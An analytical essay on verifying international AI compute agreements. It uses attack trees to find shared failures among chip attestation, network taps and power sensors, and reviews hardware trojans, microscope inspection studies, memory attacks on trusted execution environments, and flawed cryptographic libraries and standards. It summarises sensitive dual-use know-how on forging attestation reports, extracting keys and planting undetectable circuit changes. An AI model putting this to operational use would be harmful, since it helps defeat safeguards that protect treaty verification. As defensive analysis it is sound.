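Adding a second foundry brings most of the benefit. Adding a third, so that the taps and sensors come from different foundries, helps little as long as they share an analysis cluster. Adding a second cluster helps much more once the foundries are separate. Only the last design reaches the 0.14 percent that the careless calculation gave for the first.

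These gains depend on the foundries actually being separate. If the Prover's government could give secret orders to both F1 and F2, they would behave as a single event and the figure would return to 1.29 percent. The map therefore needs to list each foundry's owner and legal jurisdiction as well as its name.

### What the two off-chip layers share

The network taps and analog sensors in the RAND design are "off-chip" layers, because they monitor the AI chips from outside. Baker and colleagues present them as redundant, but a dependency map lists several of the same dependencies for both.

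One possible single point of failure is the trusted cluster that analyses the data. If both layers use the same cluster, it corresponds to event C in the example. The Verifier would supply, guard and operate the cluster, while the Prover would supervise its use and limit what information leaves it.

The chips inside the cluster may be a deeper shared dependency. The Verifier may want to use the same kind of chip as the Prover so that it can repeat the Prover's work directly, but a backdoor in that chip could corrupt the check. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's own hardware, and modelling how the Prover's chip should behave. The Verifier could also emulate the chip in software, but an expert they interviewed warned that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing and would be practical only for very small tests.

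Physical guarding is another shared dependency. The tap layer needs inspections, cameras and physical barriers to rule out hidden connections, and the sensor layer needs tamper-proof server enclosures. The same cameras and inspectors would probably protect both, so a Prover that got past them might be able to bypass a tap and alter a power meter on the same visit.

Both layers also start from the Prover's declarations. They are supposed to catch false declarations, but they are vulnerable to false background information that the Verifier takes on trust. To analyse the taps' data, the Verifier must know what the chips' instructions mean, and to analyse the sensors' data it must know how fast the chips can compute. If the chip designer works with the Prover, both descriptions may be false. Baker and colleagues propose re-running samples of instructions, comparing new chips with known ones,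 and taking some chips apart layer by layer under a microscope.

At some subgoals, the tap layer and the sensor layer are hard to distinguish. For Subgoal 1.B, which concerns whether the declared models comply with the rules, Baker and colleagues list only one off-chip mechanism, evaluations on separate trusted chips, so the two layers seem to be the same. For Subgoal 1.A, the tap layer would analyse traffic while the sensor layer would rely on re-running parts of the work. But they concede that taps placed further from the chips, which are easier to build, may serve more as a supplement to re-running than as an independent guarantee. An attack tree with separate branches for the two layers at these subgoals would overstate the redundancy.

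The computers that do the checking may contain further hidden links. In a table of security options, Baker and colleagues divide these computers into five levels: the Verifier's application, the operating system, the hypervisor (a program that keeps virtual machines apart), the firmware and the hardware. For each level they list ways to disclose the design, confirm that it is authentic, test it and repair it. The checks on the upper levels depend on the lower ones, down to the hardware.

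Harack and colleagues argue that the credibility of a digital claim typically depends on every level beneath it, from the data centre's infrastructure and network to the processors, memory and software. They advise assuming that any system has vulnerabilities unless it has undergone years or decades of extreme scrutiny. In an attack tree, each digital layer therefore sits above an OR gate with many inputs. If a layer relies on six parts, each with a 2 percent chance of compromise, it fails 11.4 percent of the time. Two such layers both fail 1.3 percent of the time if they share no parts, and 7.9 percent of the time if they share four.

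Two measures could shorten the list of shared parts. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could run the same computation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results. This would expose a backdoor in one device, although coordinated backdoors could still produce matching results. Harack and colleagues point out that some cryptographic proofs can be checked without knowing anything about the computer that produced them. The Verifier then has to trust only its own computer, so the Prover's whole system can be removed from that branch of the attack tree.

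### Costs, skills and the kind of attacker

The probabilities in the worked example are invented, and nobody has good data to replace them. Schneier shows that a tree can instead contain costs, required skills or special equipment. An OR gate takes the cost of the cheapest option below it, and an AND gate takes the sum of the costs below it. In one version of the safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If better pay raises the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes a threat that costs $60,000, so a $60,000 increase in the bribe raises the attacker's minimum cost by only $40,000.

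Ranking the cut sets by cost can give a different order from ranking them by probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that compromising the foundry costs the Prover $100 million, the analysis cluster $40 million, the vendor key $20 million, and each individual tap or sensor $10,000. For a violation on 1,000 servers with one tap and one sensor each, {V, T, S} is the cheapest route at $40 million, even though it was the least likely in the earlier calculation. On 10,000 servers it costs $220 million, and {V, C} becomes the cheapest at $60 million, while the foundry still costs $100 million.

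Shared events cause errors here as well. In a bottom-up calculation for 10,000 servers, the cluster, at $40 million, is the cheapest way to defeat both the tap layer and the sensor layer. Adding the costs for both layers and the $20 million key gives $100 million, but this counts the cluster twice, and the actual cost is $60 million. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that bottom-up calculation remains correct for measures that don't change when the same event is counted twice. One such measure is the highest skill an attack requires, since using the same skill twice does not require a more skilled attacker.

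The attacker's position can matter more than any of these numbers. Schneier notes that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison, while bored graduate students are unlikely to try bribery or blackmail. In AI verification, a company might have to steal the vendor's key, but a state that controls the vendor could demand it. If V is certain, the cut sets in the worked example shrink to {F}, {C} and {T, S}, and the chance that all three layers fail rises from 1.3 to 6.9 percent. The analysis cluster becomes a single point of failure even though the equipment has not changed. A Verifier should therefore redraw the tree for each kind of Prover it might face.

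### Published threat models

Nobody appears to have published an attack tree for a complete AI verification scheme. The nearest equivalents from 2025 and 2026 are structured lists of attackers and attacks, mostly for hardware inside or next to the AI chip.

Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial firms would mainly exploit weak software or disguise their workloads. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack individual chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage at a critical moment. States could edit circuits or reverse-engineer a chip completely, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is implausible even for them. Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage the more serious threat from states, because one change can spread through an entire production run. In the worked example, the Prover would have to repeat T or S on each device but carry out F only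 once.

Ansari also identifies a single point of failure in the design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The paper proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and checks how the chip is used. One hardened enclosure is easier to defend than many exposed parts, but the whole design depends on the processor inside it. The paper calls for fully open and auditable devices so that all parties can trust them.

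*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Its threat model covers a secret project with about $1 billion to spend and, more ambitiously, a state with physical access to the chips. The paper lists attacks on the hardware and on the external systems, with countermeasures for each. Disabling the blocks by editing the circuits would take thousands of precise edits per chip. The list also includes backdoors inserted during design or manufacturing, and such a backdoor could presumably be in every block from the start. Counting the blocks is therefore a poor way to measure protection against backdoors, though it works well for circuit editing.

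Lists of this kind do not show which attacks an adversary must combine, whereas an attack tree shows this with AND gates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends layering defences so that an adversary is less likely to bypass them all, and an attack tree could be used to test whether a particular set of layers achieves this. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) uses attack trees as one step in a method for securing generative AI systems against threats such as contaminated training data, but the method is not designed to check whether a system's owner is keeping an agreement.

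Scher and Thiergart's report already provides some of the material for a verification tree. They organise it by policy goal and preview the technical "building blocks" that each goal requires. A block that several goals need is a good place to start looking for shared failures.

### Causes that the tree leaves out

A tree contains only the causes that its authors thought of. The *Fault Tree Handbook* warns that a tree is not exhaustive and covers only the faults that the analyst considers most credible. Schneier recommends passing the tree to other people so that they can add attacks, over several months if necessary, but accepts that some may still be missing. In AI verification, the Prover is better placed than the Verifier to find these missing attacks, because it knows more about its own suppliers, staff and secret research.

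The handbook uses a diamond to mark events that the analyst has not developed further, either because they seem unimportant or because information is lacking. A Verifier could use it for a foundry it has not been able to inspect or a supplier whose own suppliers are unknown. A branch that ends in many diamonds deserves more investigation, even if its estimated probability is low.

Hidden links can also remain between the basic events. The calculation above treated V and C as independent, which gave {V, C} a probability of 0.25 percent. If the same administrator had access to the vendor key and the analysis cluster, both might fail together. In the extreme case where they always do, all three layers fail 5.95 percent of the time, as often as chip attestation alone, so the taps and sensors add no protection. The dependency map should therefore include people as well as parts.

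Ordinary trees also ignore the order of events. The Prover must sabotage a foundry before the foundry makes the chips, but can tamper with a tap at any time after installation. Some attack trees have a special gate for steps that must happen in sequence. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left open the problem of how to do calculations efficiently for trees with both sequences and shared branches. Analysts could still handle a small verification tree by working through the possible orders one by one.

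Publishing a detailed tree would let outside experts correct it, but would also show a cheater the cheapest attacks. Baker and colleagues address the same tradeoff for verification mechanisms, and suggest opening some details to public scrutiny while keeping others secret. The parties might similarly publish the tree's structure and the shared suppliers, while each Verifier keeps its cost estimates and list of unrepaired weaknesses private.

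## Hardware trojans as a failure shared by chips and monitoring devices

In the worked example with three layers, a compromised foundry was the only single event that could defeat all of them. The foundry would do this by inserting hardware trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip during design or manufacture. A trojan usually stays inactive until a rare condition triggers it, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Software updates cannot remove it, because it is part of the circuit.

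Attestation does not expose a trojan either. An altered chip can report the correct firmware hash while its circuits do something else. The signature on the report proves only that the chip holds a key the manufacturer vouches for. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, counts this reliance on the manufacturer among the serious limitations of today's secure processors.

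### Where someone could alter a chip

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) explains that most companies that design chips do not make them, because factories are so expensive. In the typical path described in HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, the owner of a circuit design may pass it to an outside design house, which uses software to turn it into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every part. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon. Packaging then mounts the finished pieces of silicon, called dies, in a case with electrical connections.

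Someone could insert a trojan at each step. A member of the design team could add a hidden function. Designers also buy circuit blocks from other companies, for example to control memory or encrypt data, and may be unable to check everything inside them. The design software could change a circuit while converting it into a layout. A thief or a foundry employee could edit the layout file before production. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that one person with access to the files could do this without the rest of the factory knowing. The foundry could also change how it treats the silicon without changing the layout. During packaging, someone could swap a genuine die for an altered one.

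These routes differ in how many devices they affect. A change to the design or the masks goes into every chip made from them, whereas a swapped die affects only one device. The Verifier has to consider this difference when deciding how many devices to examine.

### How one cause reaches both the chip and its monitor

An AI chip and a network tap would need trojans with different effects. The chip would have to sign a false account of its work, and the tap would have to omit some traffic while still producing records that look normal. One organisation could still insert both trojans, because a foundry that makes both devices has their layouts and can alter each as needed.

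A single alteration to a licensed block or a design program might be enough to affect both devices. If the AI chip and the tap contain the same encryption block, a trojan in that block is in both. Accidental flaws can spread in the same way. An attacker who compromised a popular design program could reach every chip designed with it, though it would be hard to write one change that did something useful to the attacker in two very different circuits.

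The supply chain for AI chips is highly concentrated, but a monitoring device can avoid some of the same suppliers:

| Stage | Main suppliers for leading AI chips | Alternatives for a monitoring device |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Few; China has smaller suppliers |
| Licensed blocks | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence | Open-source or purpose-built blocks |
| Foundry | TSMC for most designers, SMIC for Huawei | Many, if an older process is fast enough |
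| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Many, for simple packages |

Foundries are easier to separate than design software. If American data centres used NVIDIA chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, and China supplied monitors made by SMIC in Shanghai, the two foundries would have different owners and governments. But if engineers on both sides used the same American design software, the devices would still share a supplier, and that supplier would be under the Prover's jurisdiction.

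*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* recommends building monitors from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. A foundry would find it harder to design a trojan for a circuit that does not exist yet, but some parts of an FPGA are fixed at the factory, including the part that loads the customer's configuration.

One advantage of concentrated manufacturing is that a Verifier has fewer factories to watch. Baker and colleagues list oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or supplement to examining finished chips. Foundries would have to admit inspectors to some of the most secretive factories in the world, and the inspectors would have to recognise a malicious edit among billions of legitimate shapes.

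### Two early demonstrations

Hardware trojans can be extremely small. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues modified a random number generator based on one of Intel's designs by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The wires and transistor shapes stayed the same, so an ordinary microscope image would show nothing unusual. The generator's output still passed standard statistical tests, but an attacker could predict it far more easily.

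Several layers of AI verification depend on random numbers. Devices use them to create signing keys, and Verifiers use them to choose which records to audit. A Prover that could predict both sets of numbers might forge a chip's reports and also know which false records the Verifiers would not audit.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues described a different kind of trojan in *A2* (2016). They added a tiny analog circuit to a processor. The circuit slowly stored charge when a particular signal switched often. Normal programs and tests did not fill it, but an attacker's program could do so and then gain full control of the processor. The team had the chip manufactured and confirmed that the attack worked. Baker and colleagues cite this research as a sign that examiners might find even analog trojans by taking apart the relevant area of a chip.

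Both were laboratory demonstrations, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry planting a trojan in a commercial chip. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a well-made trojan would be hard to find and hardly anyone takes chips apart to look.

### How well microscopes find altered circuits

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative test of trojan detection so far. Moos had designed four chips and had them made, so the researchers had both the chips and the design files. They could not add trojans to finished silicon, so they changed the files instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*). A second group then had to find the differences between the chips and the files without knowing what had changed or where.

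Each chip is made mostly of standard cells, small circuits that perform basic logical operations. The study's dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, has ten changes per chip. Four involve filler cells, which occupy empty space, and six replace one working cell with another of the same size. In total, 40 of about 3.4 million cells differed. The searchers removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the design files.

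They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four generations. They also raised 517 false alarms, some caused by dust. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and running the software took another two to five.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026. Their method compares the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and it found all 24 replaced cells:

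| Chip generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original team chose its changes at random, while a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions, and found identical via patterns in one pair at 90 nanometres, one at 40 and five at 28. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Better images of the same kind would not distinguish the two cells in a pair, because the method relies on features that are identical in both.

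To show the consequences, they designed, but did not manufacture, a backdoor for a small open-source processor by swapping only two or three cells. The altered processor would treat every program as having the highest privilege level, so an attacker could bypass secure boot and read secret keys. In an AI chip or a monitor, a flaw like this would undermine everything the device reports.

Designers can fix the problem of identical pairs by instructing their software not to use those cells, so that any swap changes the pattern of vias. On the 28-nanometre design, this increased the area by only 0.013 percent and power use by only 0.022 percent. However, the fix works only if the designer wants the trojan to be found. Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer and an attacker who only swaps cells, and they consider defence impossible against a foundry that is not limited to swapping cells.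 A state acting together with its chip designers violates the first assumption and possibly the second.

Special imaging can reveal some changes in dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, from the University of Waterloo, tested sensors built into 28-nanometre chips. The sensors correctly classified every device as altered or unaltered, but the test covered only one benchmark trojan. A dishonest designer could also leave such sensors out or falsify their readings.

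Testers can measure a chip's power use without the designer's help. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the power use of normal microcontrollers to flag devices that behaved differently. They propose this as a middle tier between quick functional tests and slow laboratory work. The approach could screen every device instead of a sample, but it needs normal devices to learn from. If every device contained the same trojan, the model would learn the trojan's power use as normal.

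Making a layout difficult to alter also gives only partial protection. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process, while three experts looked for ways to insert trojans. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed threats and countermeasures from design to manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection. They recommend combining several techniques, applying the strictest checks to the chips whose compromise would do the most damage, and having neutral organisations carry out the verification. By that standard, monitors deserve at least as much scrutiny as the AI chips, since there are fewer of them and more depends on each one. Combining inspection methods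 has the same problem as layering verification, because it helps only if the same trojan does not evade them all.

### Examining a random sample

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so a Verifier can only examine a sample. The formula for random audits applies again, with an extra term because an examination may miss an alteration. If a fraction f of the devices is altered, and an examination finds the alteration with probability s, then k randomly chosen devices reveal it with probability

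1 − (1 − fs)ᵏ

With f = 1 percent and a perfect examination (s = 1), 300 samples give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered device. If the examination finds the alteration only half the time, the chance falls to 78 percent, and the Verifier needs about 600 samples to get back to 95 percent.

For AI chips, 1 percent is a reasonable target. A Prover with 100,000 chips would have to alter 1,000 of them to reach it, and large-scale violations need thousands. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, destroying 300 would cost $9 million, compared with $3 billion for the whole stock.

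Monitors are a harder case, because one altered gateway could hide a lot of traffic and a data centre may have only a few. The Verifier can compensate by ordering more than it needs. Suppose it buys 40 monitors, picks 20 at random to take apart, and installs the rest. If the Prover has altered one, a perfect examination has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If the Prover has altered five, the chance of finding at least one is about 98 percent. The Verifier must wait until delivery to choose which monitors to examine, and both sides have to guard the rest until installation.

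The formula also treats each examination as a new chance to find the alteration. This is reasonable if examiners miss things because of dust or blurred images, but not if their method cannot detect the alteration. If the Prover has swapped two cells that look identical, s is zero, so the probability of detection is zero whether the Verifier examines 300 chips or 30,000.

A mask-level trojan is in every device, so f is 100 percent. One sample is therefore enough if the inspection method can detect the trojan; otherwise, even destructive inspection of the entire production run would miss it.

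The Verifier will rarely know for certain whether its method is blind. If there is a 10 percent chance that it is, no number of samples can raise the chance of detection above 90 percent. Audits of a recording that the Prover may have bypassed have a similar limit. The Verifier would do better to spend money on a second method with different blind spots, such as dopant-sensitive imaging of a few chips, than on more samples.

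Puschner and colleagues compared each chip with its design file, which works only if the file itself is free of trojans. If the designer, a licensed block or the design software introduced the trojan before the layout was finished, the chip and the file will match. Baker and colleagues therefore have the Verifier confirm first that the chip matches the claimed layout, and then that the layout matches a claimed circuit that contains no backdoor. The Verifier could do the second check by running the design software again and comparing the results, but this may give a slightly different layout each time, and modern chip design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Running the software again would also reproduce any trojan it had introduced.

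### The cost of faster teardowns

Time is the other obstacle. Thummala and colleagues estimate that thorough laboratory examinations take days to weeks per device. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph roughly one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. NVIDIA's H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so at the same speed a single microscope would need more than three years to photograph one layer of one chip, and about 1,000 years to do the same for 300 chips. The H100's features are also much smaller, which would probably make imaging slower.

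Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to inspect chips in parallel. A laboratory can examine many sampled chips at once. It can scan the same layer with several electron beams, and they note that machines for writing chip masks already have 260,000 beams each. It can also assign a different layer to each copy of the chip, instead of removing and scanning up to 100 layers one after another.

They acknowledge that all this would be expensive. Assigning one layer to each copy can also require far more chips. If every chip has the same alteration, 100 copies cover 100 layers and cost $3 million at the price assumed above. If only 1 percent of chips are altered, in a single unknown layer, the Verifier needs 300 copies per layer for a 95 percent chance of finding the alteration, or 30,000 chips worth $900 million. Working on layers in parallel therefore suits trojans in the masks much better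 than swapped dies.

Scanning only the most sensitive part of the chip, such as the security module that holds the keys, would take less time. If the module occupies one square millimetre, a microscope as fast as the one in the 2023 study could photograph a layer of it in a day and a half. But the trojan could be somewhere else. Baker and colleagues also warn that the Verifier must confirm that a root of trust is connected to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy, which means tracing at least some of the wiring outside the module.

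### Trusted foundries and vintage processors

A Verifier could buy chips from a foundry it trusts instead of searching for trojans. Baker and colleagues mention the US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible model. Such arrangements struggle to keep up with the commercial industry, where a new leading-edge factory can cost $20 billion or more. In 2017, a working group of NDIA, the main US defence industry association, looked for ways to make commercial foundries safe enough for sensitive military chips. It recommended a new review process to approve the use of commercial foundries for selected chips.

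Performance matters less for monitors than for chips, so a foundry with older equipment could make a tap or a sensor at lower cost and with larger features that are easier to inspect. The political problem is greater, since US trust in a foundry makes Beijing suspect it. The Prover would have to let the Verifier's devices into its data centres, where a trojan could steal its models. A trusted foundry protects only the side that trusts it, so the other side would still want to examine samples or limit what the devices can send out.

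The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed a different solution in 2019 for inspecting nuclear warheads. An inspector needs to know whether an object is a real warhead, but must not see the detailed radiation measurements, which could reveal the warhead's design. Both sides therefore need to trust the computer that analyses the measurements and displays only a yes or no. Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that was used in the Apple II. Nobody had yet thought of such inspections when the chip was designed, so its makers could hardly have planted a trojan to subvert them. With about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, it is also simple enough for both sides to examine in full.

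Old processors are cheap but slow. The 6502 runs at about one million cycles per second, while a single 100-gigabit network link carries 12,500 bytes in each of those cycles, so the chip could not hash that traffic. It could, however, record a power meter's reading every second, or compare two hashes and report whether they match. The parties would also need to obtain genuine old chips, since a modern copy with an old label could contain a trojan, and to find equally trustworthy memory and other parts.

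Even a flawless old processor can check only the data it receives. If it compares hashes from a modern tap, and a trojan in the tap has left out the forbidden traffic, the processor will correctly report that the hashes match. An old processor can protect the last step of a check, but the modern devices that collect the evidence still need separate suppliers or their own inspection.

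## Compromised keys and design flaws shared across vendors

A Prover that obtains the right signing key can also forge device reports with valid signatures, without altering the devices. Copying a key leaves no mark in the silicon, so even a perfect examination of the chips would not reveal the theft.

### What a stolen signing key makes possible

The damage depends on which key the Prover has. A vendor's firmware-signing key would let it produce altered firmware that every chip trusting that key would load at start-up. With the key a vendor uses to certify its devices, the Prover could certify devices that do not exist and sign any report in their names. A single chip's attestation key is less valuable because it can sign reports only for that chip.

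Layers that look separate can also depend on the same vendor key. In the earlier worked example, compromising the vendor key V could defeat only chip attestation. Suppose that the network tap and the power sensor also contain security modules from that vendor and trust the same key. Compromising V would then defeat all three layers, and the chance that they all fail would rise from 1.3 percent to about 6 percent.

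Microsoft's email servers accept a signed token as proof of a user's identity, and a Chinese espionage group known as Storm-0558 obtained a key that could sign such tokens. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the group got into the accounts on 15 May 2023, and Microsoft began to investigate after a customer complained on 16 June. SC Media reports that the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, counted more than 500 compromised mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US Secretary of Commerce's. The group took 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Stack notes that Microsoft had not replaced the key for seven years. According to Duo, the operation may have started as early as 2021, so the group may have held the key for much longer than the month it spent reading mail unnoticed.

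Microsoft had issued the key for consumer accounts. It worked on government mail only because the software failed to check which kind of key had signed a token, so the intended limit on the key's use gave no protection. Checking signatures could not expose the intrusion either, because the forged tokens passed. The State Department noticed it in separate logs of who had opened which mailbox. In AI verification, a power reading that does not match a chip's report could likewise expose a forgery with a valid signature, provided the power sensor does not depend on the same key.

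### Memory attacks on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

Stealing a vendor's central key is hard, but in 2025 researchers showed that extracting keys from individual servers is cheap. Confidential Computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts whatever this area stores in the server's memory and signs reports about the software inside the area. Intel sells the technology as SGX and TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's version for AI chips builds on these products. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party checks a report from the NVIDIA chip together with one from the Intel processor that controls it.

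The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, both from autumn 2025, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) then attacked servers with the current type, DDR5, using second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

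Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, and could then sign SGX and TDX reports for software running without protection. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. With a forged Intel report, they could also present the attestation of an NVIDIA chip in another computer as their own and run AI workloads unprotected, without having to break an NVIDIA chip.

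The Intel and AMD products both use deterministic encryption, which means that if a program writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer who cannot read the data can still recognise repetitions and sometimes infer secrets from them. An earlier Intel design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version handles up to a terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend towards accepting weaker resistance to physical attack in return for low overhead. Intel and AMD are competitors with separate engineers and chips, yet both made this trade-off. A Verifier that bought from both for redundancy would have structural separation but not independence, because the two products share the same weakness.

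All of these attacks require someone to fit a small device between a memory module and its slot. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. A Prover that owns the data centre already meets both conditions, which would be hard for an outsider attacking a commercial cloud to meet.

The vendors do not aim to provide the protection that a treaty would need. Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), reaffirms that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and AMD's, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the same and announces no fix. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for customers who trust their cloud company to guard its servers and mainly fear hackers or other tenants. In AI verification, however, the company guarding the servers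 may be the one under suspicion.

Someone who steals one processor's attestation key can sign reports that a remote party cannot distinguish from that processor's own, which Keysight (2025) calls "Break Once, Run Everywhere". A treaty Verifier could do better than an ordinary customer by keeping a register of the Prover's processors and expecting a separate report from each. The Prover would then have to extract a key from every server it wanted to misuse. At $1,000 per server, that would cost $1 million for 1,000 servers, and less if it reused the equipment. The attack would therefore be slower and involve more people, but the cost would still be small for a state.

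The same flaw could also affect the other technical layers. A network tap built around one of these processors would sit in the Prover's data centre and be as exposed as the AI servers. The trusted analysis cluster would be less exposed, because Baker and colleagues envisage a small one that both sides can physically secure.

### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits another weakness shared by Intel and AMD processors, which cannot tell whether encrypted data in memory are current and so accept old data as new. On Intel TDX, the team could forge attestation reports. Their device can be installed in minutes and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 attacks needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which would have made them easier for an inspector to notice.

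AMD's products also had flaws that an attacker could exploit with software alone. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misled the processor's security controller during startup and could then read and change protected data and forge reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack with similar results.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated a mechanism that AMD had designed to limit the damage from old flaws. Each chip contains a secret seed and derives its signing key from it by repeated hashing. In simplified form, the key for firmware version v comes from

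H^(255 − v)(seed)

where H is the hash function and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Version 10 needs 245 rounds and version 11 needs 244. Someone who steals the secret for version 10 cannot undo a round to reach version 11, so an update should shut out a thief. Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone holding a chip's seed can calculate its key for every version, so a valid report that the chip runs patched firmware is no longer evidence that it does.

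| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Access to protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA attestation | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Forged Intel reports, misused NVIDIA reports |
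| Seed extraction (2026) | AMD Milan processors | Control of the server's software and firmware | Forged reports for any firmware version |
| FABRICKED and Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | Altered data and forged reports |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, plus control of the server | Stale data, forged reports on Intel TDX |

### One library in many products

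Vendors can share a flaw more directly by using the same code. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues discovered a weakness, which they named ROCA, in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library created keys for RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding two secret prime numbers from their product. To save time, the library chose the primes in a pattern that left far too few possibilities. Anyone with a device's public key could calculate the private key. For the common 2,048-bit size, renting the computing power cost at most about $20,000 to $40,000 at 2017 prices.

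The library had been used since at least 2012 in products that had passed official security certification. Infineon's chips were in national identity cards, login tokens and the security modules of laptops from several manufacturers. A buyer would have seen no connection between these products from the names on them. Unlike the memory attacks, ROCA required no access to the device.

Such a flaw could undo a Verifier's efforts to keep the layers separate. In the worked example, the best design used three foundries and two analysis clusters, and all three layers failed together only 0.14 percent of the time. If every layer used the same key-generation library and there were a 2 percent chance that the Prover could exploit a flaw in it, the figure would rise to about 2.1 percent. The dependency map should therefore include a row for cryptographic libraries. ROCA was easy to trace once disclosed,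 because a quick test on a public key shows whether the faulty library generated it.

### Shared standards and the question of backdoors

Devices that share no code may still follow the same cryptographic standard. Intel's and AMD's attestation keys both use ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. A general method of breaking ECDSA would make both vendors' reports worthless at once. If the Verifier and Prover are from rival states, each also has to consider whether the other side planted a weakness in the standard.

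This happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2006. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and whoever chose them could know a secret relation between them. Anyone who knew that relation could predict all later output from a short stretch of it. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possibility in 2007, and NIST dropped its support in 2013 after leaked documents implicated the National Security Agency (NSA). Cook (2026) states in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

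Someone else can also take over a backdoor. Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, used the generator with its own point in some firewalls. Unknown intruders replaced that point with another in 2012, and Juniper discovered the change only in 2015. A state that plants a weakness in shared verification equipment therefore risks giving its rival a way in.

Many people had a similar suspicion about the elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000. Part of each curve came from hashing a "seed" number, which the NSA had supplied without explaining its origin. The usual story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds by hashing a joke about deserving a raise. But if the NSA had tried enough seeds, it might have found one that produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

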